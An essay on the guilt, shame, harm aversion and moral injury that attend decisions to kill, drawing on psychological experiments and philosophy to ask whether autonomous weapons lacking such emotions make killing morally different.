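# Guilt and the decision to kill, in people and in machines

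## The emotions that attend killing, and the question they raise

An officer who approves an air strike decides that particular people will die, and often suffers emotionally as a result. The psychological burden of killing is the dread, distress, guilt and lasting harm that a person suffers through killing someone or deciding that someone will die. People can suffer it even if they believe, both at the time and later, that they chose correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether it has any moral importance beyond the suffering itself. The disagreement now matters in practice because engineers can build weapons that pick their own targets and, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.

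Suppose the target is a house where a rocket crew is sleeping. Drone footage shows two more adults inside, and nobody in the operations room knows who they are. A military lawyer has advised that the strike would be lawful. The crew will probably fire again at dawn, and the officer has ten minutes to decide.

The first emotion is likely to be moral anxiety, the unease of a person who is about to act and is not sure that the act is right. It may include anticipatory guilt, the guilt a person expects to feel if they act, which can stop them from acting. The officer thinks about the two unknown adults and asks for another pass of the drone. Fear of a court-martial might produce the same request, so an onlooker could not tell which emotion was behind it.

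The next emotion is harm aversion, a reluctance to cause harm, felt at the moment of the order. It can be a response to the act itself (saying the word that releases the bomb) or to the result (two strangers dead). One officer may find the word hard to say even when sure that only the crew is in the house. Another may say it easily but dwell on the casualty estimate.

Afterwards the officer learns that the two adults were a couple who rented the back room. The officer may feel regret, the wish that things had gone otherwise, which anyone who hears about the couple could share. The officer may also feel guilt, the painful judgement that one has done a particular wrong, with an urge to repair it. That guilt may take the form of remorse, which focuses on the victim and the harm done to them, so that the officer thinks more about the couple than about the officer's own record. Some people recover,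 while others develop moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate their moral beliefs.

### Guilt and its neighbours

Guilt has three elements: a judgement (I did that, and it was wrong), a painful feeling, and an urge to confess, apologise or make amends. They usually occur together, but each can occur alone. A retired general may judge calmly that he bombed the wrong village. A government may compensate a victim's family because its policy requires it, without anyone in the ministry feeling much. The officer in the example may feel the full pain of guilt while still believing that the strike was right. Philosophers' terms for cases like the officer's include Bernard Williams's "agent-regret", the regret a person feels at having caused a harm even without fault, and "dirty hands", the situation of someone who does what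 is right on balance but still does a wrong in doing it.

Research on guilt gives some reason to expect less of it in war than the example suggests. *The Moral Emotions* (Haidt, 2003), a survey of the psychological literature, relies on a review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who concluded that people feel guilt overwhelmingly about harming those with whom they have a close, caring relationship. People can also feel guilty about harming a stranger, but less often and less strongly. The people an officer kills are nearly always strangers, and many are enemies. Baumeister's review covered guilt in general, not killing, so applying it to war is an inference. If that inference holds, guilt will tend to be faint in some of the cases where the harm is greatest.

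Shame is the painful judgement that one is a bad or lesser person, with an urge to hide. According to *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank on Feelings of Shame*, a study of children aged 8 to 13, the psychologist Helen Block Lewis separated guilt from shame by which word is stressed: "I did *that* wrong" is guilt, and "*I* did that wrong" is shame. June Tangney and her collaborators built a research programme on this distinction, and Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek (2007) weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the two emotions in *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior*. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* summarises and then criticises an earlier account by Tangney and Ronda Dearing, whose central idea is that people find an act much easier to undo or make up for than a self. Guilt therefore tends to lead to apology and repair,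 while shame tends to lead to withdrawal and angry outbursts, and in the long run to depression and addiction. For the officer, guilt might mean reporting the mistake and asking why nobody had identified the couple, while shame might mean deleting the footage.

But shame can also move people to make amends. In studies collected in *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective*, members of a group who felt ashamed of what it had done were more willing to support reparations to its victims, though a wish to protect the group's reputation explained part of the effect. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* offers a different distinction, defining shame as the sense that one lacked the power to live up to one's ideal, and guilt as the sense that one had the power, and the willingness, to do harm. (By that test an officer who froze while rockets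 hit a barracks would feel shame, and an officer who killed the couple would feel guilt.) In 1994, Tangney and others found evidence against the older idea that shame needs an audience and guilt does not. In the descriptions of both emotions they collected from several hundred children and adults, solitary shame was at least as common as solitary guilt.

*The Moralizing Effect* points out that ordinary speakers do not consistently distinguish "guilt" from "shame" either. The two emotions also often occur together, so a soldier who tells an interviewer that he feels guilty may be feeling shame, or both. This makes it hard to tell from veterans' own words which emotion killing produces.

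Researchers also disagree about whether guilt makes people want to suffer. Psychoanalysts have long thought that it does. Haidt reports that experiments and surveys lend the idea little support, and that guilty people apologise and confess to restore a relationship. But *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* lists self-punishment and repair as the two things guilt is likely to motivate. The question matters more for killing than for most wrongs because the killer can no longer make amends to the victim, and can only help the family or others in similar danger.

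Fear and disgust are easier to tell from guilt. Fear is a response to danger, mostly to oneself or one's close kin. Disgust is a response to things that seem foul or degraded, and it brings an urge to get away from them and wash. An officer who watches the footage may feel disgust at the bodies without any thought of having done wrong.

### Haidt's four families

Haidt's survey is also the source of a classification that later writers on robots took over. He treats an emotion as more or less moral according to two features. Events in which the person has no stake can set it off, and it moves the person to benefit others or to uphold the social order. He calls his own placing of the emotions on these two scales "highly speculative". The main ones fall into four families:

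| Family | Emotions | What sets them off | What they urge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-condemning | Contempt, anger, disgust | Other people's wrongs, or people who seem low or degraded | Revenge or redress (anger); avoidance (disgust); coldness (contempt) |
| Self-conscious | Shame, embarrassment, guilt | One's own failings and violations | Hiding (shame, embarrassment); repair (guilt) |
| Other-suffering | Compassion | Another's suffering | Help and comfort |
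| Other-praising | Gratitude, elevation (being moved by another's goodness) | Good deeds | Repaying the giver; becoming a better person |

Anger and contempt are as relevant to killing as guilt is. Anger brings a wish for revenge, and Haidt counts anger among the most typical moral emotions because people feel it on behalf of strangers. Contempt weakens compassion by making its targets seem like non-persons. Moral emotions can therefore push a person towards killing as well as away from it, and a decision-maker without them would have neither push.

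Guilt rarely meets the requirement that an emotion respond to events in which the person has no stake, because it nearly always concerns something the person did. Haidt gets around this by considering which human emotions a perfectly selfish creature would lack. Such a creature would follow the rules wherever it expected punishment, but it would feel no guilt "over harms that only he knew about". Guilt therefore differs in practice from the fear of a court-martial, because an officer restrained only by that fear has no reason to hold back once a strike is certain to stay secret. Haidt thinks psychopaths resemble the selfish creature, and he names their complete lack of shame, embarrassment and guilt as one of their most noticeable traits.

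He adds that his map is a Western researcher's best guess about his own culture. Anthropologists have described societies where people barely develop guilt as a concept, and a single emotion close to shame regulates most moral behavior. An argument that a sound decision to kill requires guilt in particular may partly reflect the culture its author grew up in.

### Weapons without these emotions

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People may still have decided beforehand where it operates and what kinds of target it looks for, and in some designs a supervisor can call off an attack. A US Defense Department directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines the term in nearly these words. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United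 Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), likewise counts a system as autonomous even when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

In 2026, as delegates were finishing their final report, the chair of that group distinguished between a particular formation that the attacking personnel have themselves identified and a class of targets, according to a United Nations transcript. If people name only the class, and the system determines which objects in it to strike, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. If such a system had struck the house with the rocket crew, the officer would have approved only a class, say rocket launchers within a certain district, and perhaps a day earlier. Nobody would have decided about that house or spent ten minutes worrying about the two adults in it. The officer might well feel guilt on hearing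 of the couple, but would have had no particular victim to feel anxious or reluctant about beforehand, when those feelings could still have changed the outcome.

Under the same draft, people and states remain responsible because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That settles whom a court should hold responsible, but it leaves open whether anything is wrong with a killing when no one dreaded it and the machine that selected the victim cannot regret it.

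Some people compare a machine that kills to a psychopath, arguing that a person who killed without any capacity for guilt would alarm us, so a machine should too. The comparison is loose, because a psychopath has appetites and grudges that guilt might have checked, and a weapon has neither. Still, the worry extends beyond opponents of military robots. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who has designed software for lethal machines, holds that moral behaviour in robots should include moral emotions. He cites Colin Allen and co-authors for the view that a truly ethical autonomous agent may need emotions at some level, but concedes that not everyone accepts the role he gives to emotion in ethical judgement. He and his colleague Patrick Ulam built a component that models guilt and changes a military robot's behaviour after unexpectedly high battle damage.

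Arkin takes from Haidt the definition of guilt as a response to breaking moral rules, particularly where this causes harm or suffering. Haidt presents this as the traditional account and immediately refines it with the finding about close relationships, which Arkin leaves out. The omission is understandable, since a program can register a broken rule and an amount of damage, but it is hard to say what would count, for a program, as a threatened bond with the person it had harmed.

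Diplomats mostly argue on grounds other than what a machine feels. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three reasons: such weapons would risk unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering fighters, police forces might adopt them, and armed groups might acquire and misuse them. A better machine could in principle reduce the first risk. But the ICRC goes further in a public statement quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. It urged that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", and "never" is hard to defend on grounds of error rates alone. The states at that conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave themselves two more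 years to work out an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be binding.

### Three questions

People who say a machine should not kill because it cannot feel guilt may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

Whether the distress of killing improves decisions is largely a factual question. Anxiety might have prompted the extra drone pass that saved the couple, but it might also have kept the officer waiting past dawn while the crew fired. Haidt notes that people upset by the sight of suffering sometimes just try to get away from the sufferer, so distress alone does not guarantee a better choice.

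Does the distress of killing matter morally in itself, apart from its effect on decisions? Suppose two officers approve the same strike on the same information, and it kills a couple. One officer is miserable afterwards and the other sleeps soundly. Some people will think the sound sleeper has failed to give the couple something he owed them, and others that he has escaped a pointless misery. Counting casualties could not settle the disagreement, because the deaths are the same in either case. The misery might also matter simply as a harm to the officer, which whoever assigns the task ought to take into account.

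Whether something else could replace guilt depends on why guilt is valuable. If it is valuable because it makes people check twice, own up and do better next time, then a second reviewer, a strict rule or a piece of software might have the same effect, perhaps more reliably. If part of its value is that somebody minds about the dead, a substitute that changes only behaviour would not replace that part, however well it performs.

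## How reluctance to kill shapes a decision before it is made

During the ten minutes before the strike, the officer has not yet hurt anyone, so any feeling the officer has about the two unknown adults comes from imagining what the bomb would do to them or imagining giving the order. Psychologists have studied such feelings mostly through hypothetical dilemmas, and occasionally with fake weapons or electric shocks.

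The experiments on this reluctance fit a rough sequence. A person pictures the act or its victims. The picture sets off an aversion, much of it learned, and the person's blood vessels tighten and heart speeds up. The person then weighs this unpleasant feeling against the good the act would do. They decide quickly if one far outweighs the other, but if the two are close, they hesitate and may look for more information, leave the matter to chance or refuse. The evidence is better for the early steps than for the late ones.

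### From an imagined act to a bodily alarm

The psychologist James Blair suggested in 1995 how an act could become unpleasant to perform. A child who hits another child usually sees them cry, which is unpleasant. After enough repetitions, hitting feels bad even when nobody cries. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes a similar process in terms of learning theory, in which people attach a negative value to acts that have turned out badly, and that value persists even when they know the act is harmless this time.

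Blair's mechanism would explain an aversion to the harmful act itself. In an example from Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), someone stabs a boy. Aversion to the stabbing is hard to distinguish from horror at the boy's suffering, because a person could feel both at once.

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tried to separate aversion to a harmful act from aversion to its outcome by having people act out violence that hurt no one. They recruited 108 people for a study of "pretend actions" and divided them into three groups. One group performed five mock attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy metal replica of a handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone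 else do these things. The third made similar movements with no victim, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf. Everyone spent a minute thinking about each act beforehand, and the experimenter stressed every time that it was pretend.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when the small blood vessels narrow, as they tend to under threat. The formula is average arterial pressure divided by the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, times 80. A resting adult with a pressure of 90 millimetres of mercury and an output of 5 litres a minute would score 1,440. The average changes from each person's own baseline were:

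| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the mock attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched them | +34 | +10 |
| Made harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

A rise of 75 is only about 5 per cent of that resting score, but it was more than twice the rise among the watchers. The gap appeared in the first minute of contemplation, before anyone had done or seen anything, when the rise was about 90, against 31 and 30 in the other two groups. Somebody who worries only about the victim should react as strongly to watching as to doing, because the outcome is the same. Cushman and colleagues therefore infer that people are averse to the act itself, in addition to whatever they feel for victims.

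The inference is reasonable, though acting out a murder in front of a stranger may also be more embarrassing than slicing cardboard. The researchers also lost the physiological data of 33 people to equipment failures and other problems. And although the attackers and the watchers differed in how their blood vessels responded, they rated their moods afterwards as about equally bad.

It is less clear whether this bodily alarm stops anyone from doing harm. In a separate study in the same paper, volunteers counted backwards in sevens, a standard way to induce stress, and then considered a sinking lifeboat that would stay afloat only if they pushed one passenger overboard. Those whose blood vessels had tightened more during the arithmetic rated the push less acceptable. The correlation was −0.31 among 51 people, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in their ratings, and it disappeared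 when they had to answer yes or no. The study of mock attacks found a similar correlation across all three groups (−0.32), but people who had just performed the attacks answered later dilemmas much like everyone else. People whose bodies react more strongly therefore tend to be more reluctant to harm, but neither study showed a particular alarm changing a particular decision.

Other experiments come a little closer to the decision. In *Virtual Morality*, people's heart rates rose by 5.6 beats a minute when they acted in a virtual-reality dilemma, and by 1.5 when they only judged one. *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure* describes a simulated obedience task in which people who were free to choose took the harmful role in 17 per cent of trials. People under orders complied, but took slightly longer to follow harmful orders than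 neutral ones.

*Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) argues that this aversion also affects how people judge others: they condemn harmful acts partly because they would find those acts unpleasant to perform themselves. But if people learn the aversion from years of pushing and hitting others and seeing them cry, it may not extend to giving an order over a headset, which is how an officer usually kills. Cushman and colleagues make the same point about signing a torture order.

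### Two systems, and damage to one of them

Joshua Greene based the best-known theory of how alarm at killing competes with its benefit on two philosophers' puzzles. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one worker. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would throw the switch but not push the man. Eötvös Loránd University's *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others* describes a project that presented such cases to more than 27,000 people in 45 countries.

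Under Greene's dual-process account, as Cushman (2013) summarises it, an emotional system reacts against pushing, while a slower cognitive system compares the number of lives lost. The switch case mainly engages the cognitive system. That would explain why people judge the two cases differently and why the footbridge case feels harder, since the systems conflict only there. Researchers call refusing to push "deontological" and pushing "utilitarian", after the moral theories that would support each choice, although a person can refuse without holding any theory.

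If the account is right, people with a weak emotional response should approve of more sacrifices in cases like the footbridge and answer normally in other cases. Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that normal emotion depends on. The patients had kept their general intelligence and knowledge of social rules. A psychologist who did not know the hypothesis rated their capacity for guilt from interviews and relatives' reports, and found it severely impaired in five and mildly impaired in the sixth. The comparison groups were twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

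Everyone responded to 50 scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 with no moral content or on the 11 "impersonal" ones that resembled the switch. The patients approved more often than the others on the 21 "personal" scenarios, which involved harming someone directly.

The difference came entirely from the hard cases. In the eight easy personal scenarios, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient refused, as did the healthy participants. In the other 13, a repellent act would bring a large benefit, as when smothering one's baby would save a group of people. Here the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If half the healthy group approved of an act, that ratio would mean about 82 per cent of the patients did. The healthy group took longer over the hard cases than the easy ones, which fits the idea that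 hesitation comes from conflict. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit norms, which forbid harming people and also favour saving as many as possible.

Later writers have questioned what the damage takes away. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Patients with the same kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. A simple lack of emotion cannot explain both this result and the earlier one. Koenigs and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. That may be right, but it is a more complicated explanation than the loss of an emotional warning.

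The patients may also favor saving more lives because they attend to outcomes in general. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they tend to ignore intentions when they judge attempted or accidental harm. But the same review reports that they decide faster and sweat less than other people in personal dilemmas, as we would expect if they lacked an emotional alarm. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study by Moretto and colleagues (2010) in which healthy people whose skin reacted more strongly were less willing to endorse harm, while the patients showed no such reaction before they endorsed it.

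Hu and Jiang (2014) argue in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* that this region helps regulate emotion, though they consider its function still poorly specified. They also discuss a proposal by Amitai Shenhav and Greene that the region combines emotional and other information into one overall judgement. If it does, damage to the region disrupts that process but may leave the emotional response itself intact.

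Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining detailed scenes, has the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people did and showed more arousal in skin measurements. This is consistent with the link between arousal and refusal, but it fits less well with the idea that people recoil because they picture the killing vividly, since these patients presumably picture it less vividly than most people do.

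In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia patients*, people who were less averse to harming others also had less empathic concern, while their capacity for planning and control made no difference. Patil (2015) reports in *Trait psychopathy and utilitarian moral judgement* that people with psychopathic traits are less averse to both harmful acts and harmful outcomes.

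### Choices with live victims

People answering these dilemmas know that nobody will die. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) wanted to give people a choice they would believe was real. They brought students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. 192 students faced the cages, and another 83 only read a description and said what they would do.

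Of those who read the description, 34 per cent refused to press the button, compared with 16 per cent of those who faced the cages. This is hard to reconcile with the dual-process account, because live animals should arouse more emotion than a paragraph about them, and more emotion should lead to more refusals. The students at the cages were uncomfortable, even though most of them pressed the button. Their discomfort averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and 59 of them chose the maximum.

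The students had also answered ten ordinary trolley-style dilemmas in advance. Their answers did not predict who pressed the button, but students who had favoured sacrificing the few reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

The experiment did not test the kind of act that people find most aversive, because pressing the button is more like flipping the trolley switch than like the push. Many students also suspected that no shocks would follow. On average, students put the chance of this at 55 per cent, although leaving out the most sceptical did not change the results. After critics reanalysed the data, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study could not establish that trolley answers predict hypothetical choices better than real ones. The difference between the two predictions was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to test it properly. The gap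 between 34 and 16 per cent does not depend on that test.

A later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people instead of mice. Its 794 participants chose between letting two volunteers receive a real, painful shock and giving it to a third. According to the abstract, hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted what people did. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain evenly. Some explained that they did not want to be responsible for who suffered and preferred to leave it to fate, a reluctance that protects the person deciding but does little for the people being shocked.

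### The claim that most soldiers would not fire

Giving someone a mild shock is very different from killing them, and experimenters cannot ethically go much further. Writers who want evidence about real killing therefore often cite S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that in an average infantry company in the Second World War only about 15 in every 100 men used their weapons during an action, and rarely more than 20 to 25 even in the most aggressive companies. He said he learned this by interviewing whole companies soon after they fought. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, built much of *On Killing* (1995) on the figure, which he took as evidence of an inborn resistance to killing. He argued that more realistic training later raised the share who fired to over 90 per cent in Vietnam.

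Historians have found little to support Marshall's ratio. Roger Spiller, in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), could not find the counts that such a ratio would require in Marshall's surviving notes. An assistant who sat through many of the interviews did not recall Marshall asking the men whether they had fired. Spiller concluded that Marshall had apparently invented the systematic data. Robert Engen, in *Canadians Under Fire* (2009), used wartime questionnaires completed by Canadian infantry officers. The officers did not report that most of their men failed to fire, and some complained that the men fired too much. Officers cannot see everything and may have wanted to speak well of their troops, but they had no obvious reason to complain of wasted ammunition if most of the men weren't firing.

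Even an accurate count of who fired would not explain why the others didn't. A rifleman may hold his fire because he has no target, because a shot would give away his position, or because he is lying flat under machine-gun fire. Marshall's ratio, had it been real, would have grouped these men with those who could not bring themselves to kill.

The claim is still repeated. *In the age of AI, a kill that requires no killer*, a 2026 Hindustan Times essay by the former soldier Raghu Raman, says that Grossman "documented" that 75 to 80 per cent of Second World War soldiers could not bring themselves to fire directly at the enemy. Raman mentions neither Marshall nor the dispute. He argues that the moral burden of killing is the last guardrail against catastrophe, and that autonomous weapons would remove it. Cushman and colleagues also open their paper by citing Grossman for the statement that soldiers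 often deliberately miss, though their experiment does not rely on it. The claim matters more to Raman's argument, because the fewer people the moral burden holds back, the weaker it is as a guardrail.

Many soldiers have described hesitating or aiming wide, so none of this means that soldiers kill easily. But no one knows how many hesitated or aimed wide, and there is no sound basis for saying that most did.

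### Anxiety as a prompt to find out more

Reluctance could improve a decision without preventing the act if it made people examine the situation more carefully before acting. The philosopher Charlie Kurth defends a similar view in *The Anxious Mind* (2018). He argues that fear responds to a clear danger, while anxiety responds to uncertainty about a possible threat or problem. Anxiety about physical danger makes people watchful and cautious, and anxiety about other people's disapproval makes them deferential. He uses "practical anxiety" for anxiety about what one ought to do, which prompts people to deliberate, seek information and ask for advice. Moral anxiety is practical anxiety about a moral question.

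The distinction helps tell apart fear of a court-martial and moral anxiety, which both led to a request for another drone pass in the opening example. Once the military lawyer advises that the strike is lawful, an officer worried about punishment should be able to stop asking questions, while one with moral anxiety should still want to know who is in the back room.

Kurth therefore considers anxiety part of being a good moral agent. A person who felt none would treat a hard choice like an easy one and have less reason to check for mistakes. Calm people can also check their facts, out of habit or because a rule requires it. Kurth's case is strongest when no rule requires them to, because unease then both signals that something is unresolved and motivates the person to resolve it.

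Moral anxiety should ease as a person gets answers, unlike the alarm in the fake-weapons experiment. The people holding the replica gun already knew it could not hurt anyone, but their blood vessels still constricted. Aversion to an act may stay just as strong however much a person learns, so an officer who feels both aversion and moral anxiety may keep asking for information after it has stopped being useful.

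People can also relieve their anxiety by avoiding the choice, which is easier than gathering information. The participants who left the electric shock to fate got rid of their discomfort without learning anything.

### Anticipatory guilt as a price

The economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, turned anticipatory guilt into a quantity that a person can trade against gains. They hold that people feel guilty about letting others down, and they measure the let-down by what the other person expected to get. With one other person involved, the simplest version of their formula is:

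*u* = *m* − *θ* × *D*, where *D* = max(0, *E* − *x*)

- *u* is the overall value of an outcome to the person deciding.
- *m* is what that person gains, in money.
- *E* is what the other person expected to receive before anyone acted, and *x* is what they actually receive.
- *D* is the let-down, the amount by which *x* falls short of *E*. It is zero if the other person gets as much as they expected, or more.
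- *θ* (theta) is the decider's sensitivity to guilt. It is zero for someone who feels none.

If the decision affects several people, one adds up a guilt term for each of them.

In one of their examples, Cleo has 2 dollars and expects to keep them. Ann can steal the money or leave it. Stealing gains her 2 dollars but lets Cleo down by 2, so it is worth 2 − 2*θ* to her, where *θ* is her sensitivity to guilt. Leaving the money is worth 0, so Ann steals if *θ* is below 1 and leaves the money if it is above 1. For example, the theft is worth 1 to her if *θ* is 0.5 and −1 if it is 1.5.

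Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model people who mind being blamed but don't mind letting others down. Suppose Bob could have stolen the money too, and Cleo finds only that it is gone. She can't fully suspect both of them, so she places at most half the suspicion on at least one. If that is Ann, the theft is worth at least 2 − *θ* to her, and with a sensitivity of 1.5 she now steals. Ann behaves like Haidt's selfish creature, which feels no guilt over harms that nobody else knows about.

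Applying the formula to killing means replacing dollars with something like years of life. Because guilt depends on what the victim expected, the formula predicts a lot of guilt for killing a villager who expects a long life and none for killing a prisoner who has given up hope. Few people would accept that as an account of what killers ought to feel. The formula also doesn't cover aversion to acts themselves. People recoiled from using the replica gun even though doing so let nobody down, which made *D* zero. The formula does capture a trade-off in which a large enough benefit outweighs the guilt a person expects, and a person more sensitive to guilt needs a larger benefit.

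Another of their examples shows how guilt can lead a well-meaning person to the worse choice. Ann, who gains nothing either way, can give Bob 5 dollars for certain or take a risk that gives him 12 dollars half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 6. Suppose Bob expects her to take the risk, so that *E* is 6. Ann's guilt depends on how far he falls short of *E*, and it isn't offset when he gets more. If she takes the risk, he falls short by 6 half the time, an average of 3. If she plays safe, he falls short by 1. Any sensitivity to guilt above zero therefore makes her play safe, which leaves Bob a dollar worse off on average.

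### When reluctance costs lives

People show a similar reluctance about vaccines. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it completely but kills some of the children who receive it. They then asked how many vaccine deaths respondents would accept per 10,000 children. Someone who wanted as few children as possible to die would accept any number below 10. Many respondents set a much lower limit, and some would accept no vaccine deaths at all. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing.

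Suppose the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000, and a country with a million children has to decide whether to use it. The disease would kill 1,000 children without the vaccine, and the vaccine would kill 500, so refusing it would lead to 500 more deaths. If the vaccine killed 9 in 10,000, refusing it would still lead to 100 more deaths.

One can also work out how much extra weight a person who refuses gives to deaths caused by acting. This vaccine would kill 5 children for every 10 killed by the disease, so anyone who refuses it is counting one vaccine death as more than two disease deaths. For a person who would accept no vaccine deaths at all, no finite weight is high enough.

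Some people would defend that weighting on the ground that killing is worse than letting die, but this defence works less well for a vaccine than in the footbridge case. Conway treats such a vaccine as related to the trolley problem, in Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. Unlike the man pushed off the footbridge, though, every vaccinated child benefits, even those the vaccine will kill, since nobody can tell in advance who they are. The vaccine halves each child's risk of death, so a parent who refuses it chooses the larger risk for that child.

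The experimenters stipulated the figures behind the 500 deaths. Real parents may doubt such figures or the people who supply them, and a parent who refuses for that reason is not showing omission bias, which means refusing even when one believes the figures.

Ritov and Baron also varied what people knew. In some versions, the vaccine endangered only children in a particular risk group, and no test could show whether a child belonged to it. People were more reluctant to vaccinate in these versions, even though the overall chance of death was the same. It ordinarily makes sense to find out whether a child is at special risk before giving an injection, and Kurth values anxiety for prompting this sort of inquiry. But here people had no way to find out, and wanting to know more only made them more likely to leave the child exposed to the disease. The officer would be in much the same position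 if the drone could not see into the back room. Another pass would feel diligent, but it would use up time before dawn without identifying anyone.

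## What killing does to the people who have done it

What the officer feels after learning that the two adults in the back room were a couple can't change what happened to them, but it can change the officer. Many later writers draw their account of how this happens from *Moral Injury and Moral Repair in War Veterans* (2009), by the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues. In their model, the trouble starts when people judge that they have done something wrong. This conflicts with their belief that they are decent, so they look for an explanation. The officer could blame the ten-minute limit and the drone's poor view, which were specific to that night. But if the officer decides that only a callous person could have given the order, that explanation applies to everything else they do too.

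Guilt about the strike then turns into shame. Ashamed people expect condemnation, so they avoid friends and family and don't talk about what happened. Because they go over the event alone, nobody can disagree when they conclude that they are beyond forgiveness, and they may start to punish themselves.

Therapists report seeing most of these steps. For *Delivering treatment to morally injured UK military personnel and Veterans*, Williamson, Murphy and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 British clinicians, who described patients ruminating excessively, thinking of themselves as dreadful people, neglecting themselves, taking risks and self-harming. Shira Maguen, a psychologist at the University of California, San Francisco who has led much of the research on killing in war, told Angelo (2026), in *Treating Moral Injury*, about similar patients. They had withdrawn from relationships and used drugs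 or alcohol because they felt they did not deserve to be happy.

Self-punishment can also strengthen a person's belief that they deserve it. Burkman, Gloria and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment for Moral Injury*, observe that veterans often treat their self-destructive behaviour as further evidence that they are bad people. A man who drinks because he thinks he deserves no better may wreck his marriage, then take the divorce as proof that he was right.

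The model has had few thorough tests. Frankfurt, DeBeer and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat*, ran one with 310 US veterans of the wars since 2001. They measured combat exposure and sexual trauma during military service at the start, and guilt, shame and symptoms 16 months later. Veterans who had seen more combat felt more shame, and those with more shame had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The equivalent path through guilt was not statistically significant. This fits June Tangney's view that shame does more lasting damage than guilt. But guilt and shame scores correlated at 0.82 in this sample, which made it hard to separate their effects, and three earlier studies had found that guilt accounted for part of the harm. Frankfurt and colleagues also found no evidence for the model's more specific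 prediction that violating one's own values leads to shame, which then leads to illness. And because they measured shame and symptoms at the same time, they could not tell which had caused the other.

### Moral injury and fear

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston, popularized the idea of moral injury with *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994). He compared his patients with Achilles in the *Iliad*, whose commander publicly takes away the prize the army had awarded him. For Shay, moral injury requires a betrayal of what is right, by someone with legitimate authority, when the stakes are high. The officer would meet this definition if headquarters had known about the couple and kept quiet, but not through remorse alone.

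Litz and colleagues extended the idea to wrongs people commit themselves. *From active duty to activism* (Levy and Gross, 2024) quotes their definition, which also includes learning about a wrong that someone else did. Moral injury depends on whether an act violates the person's own moral beliefs, so a lawful killing can cause it. Levy and Gross think it more often follows permissible killing than murder or other crimes. Researchers now usually count both betrayal and a person's own acts as possible causes, which they call "potentially morally injurious events" because most people who go through one suffer no lasting harm.

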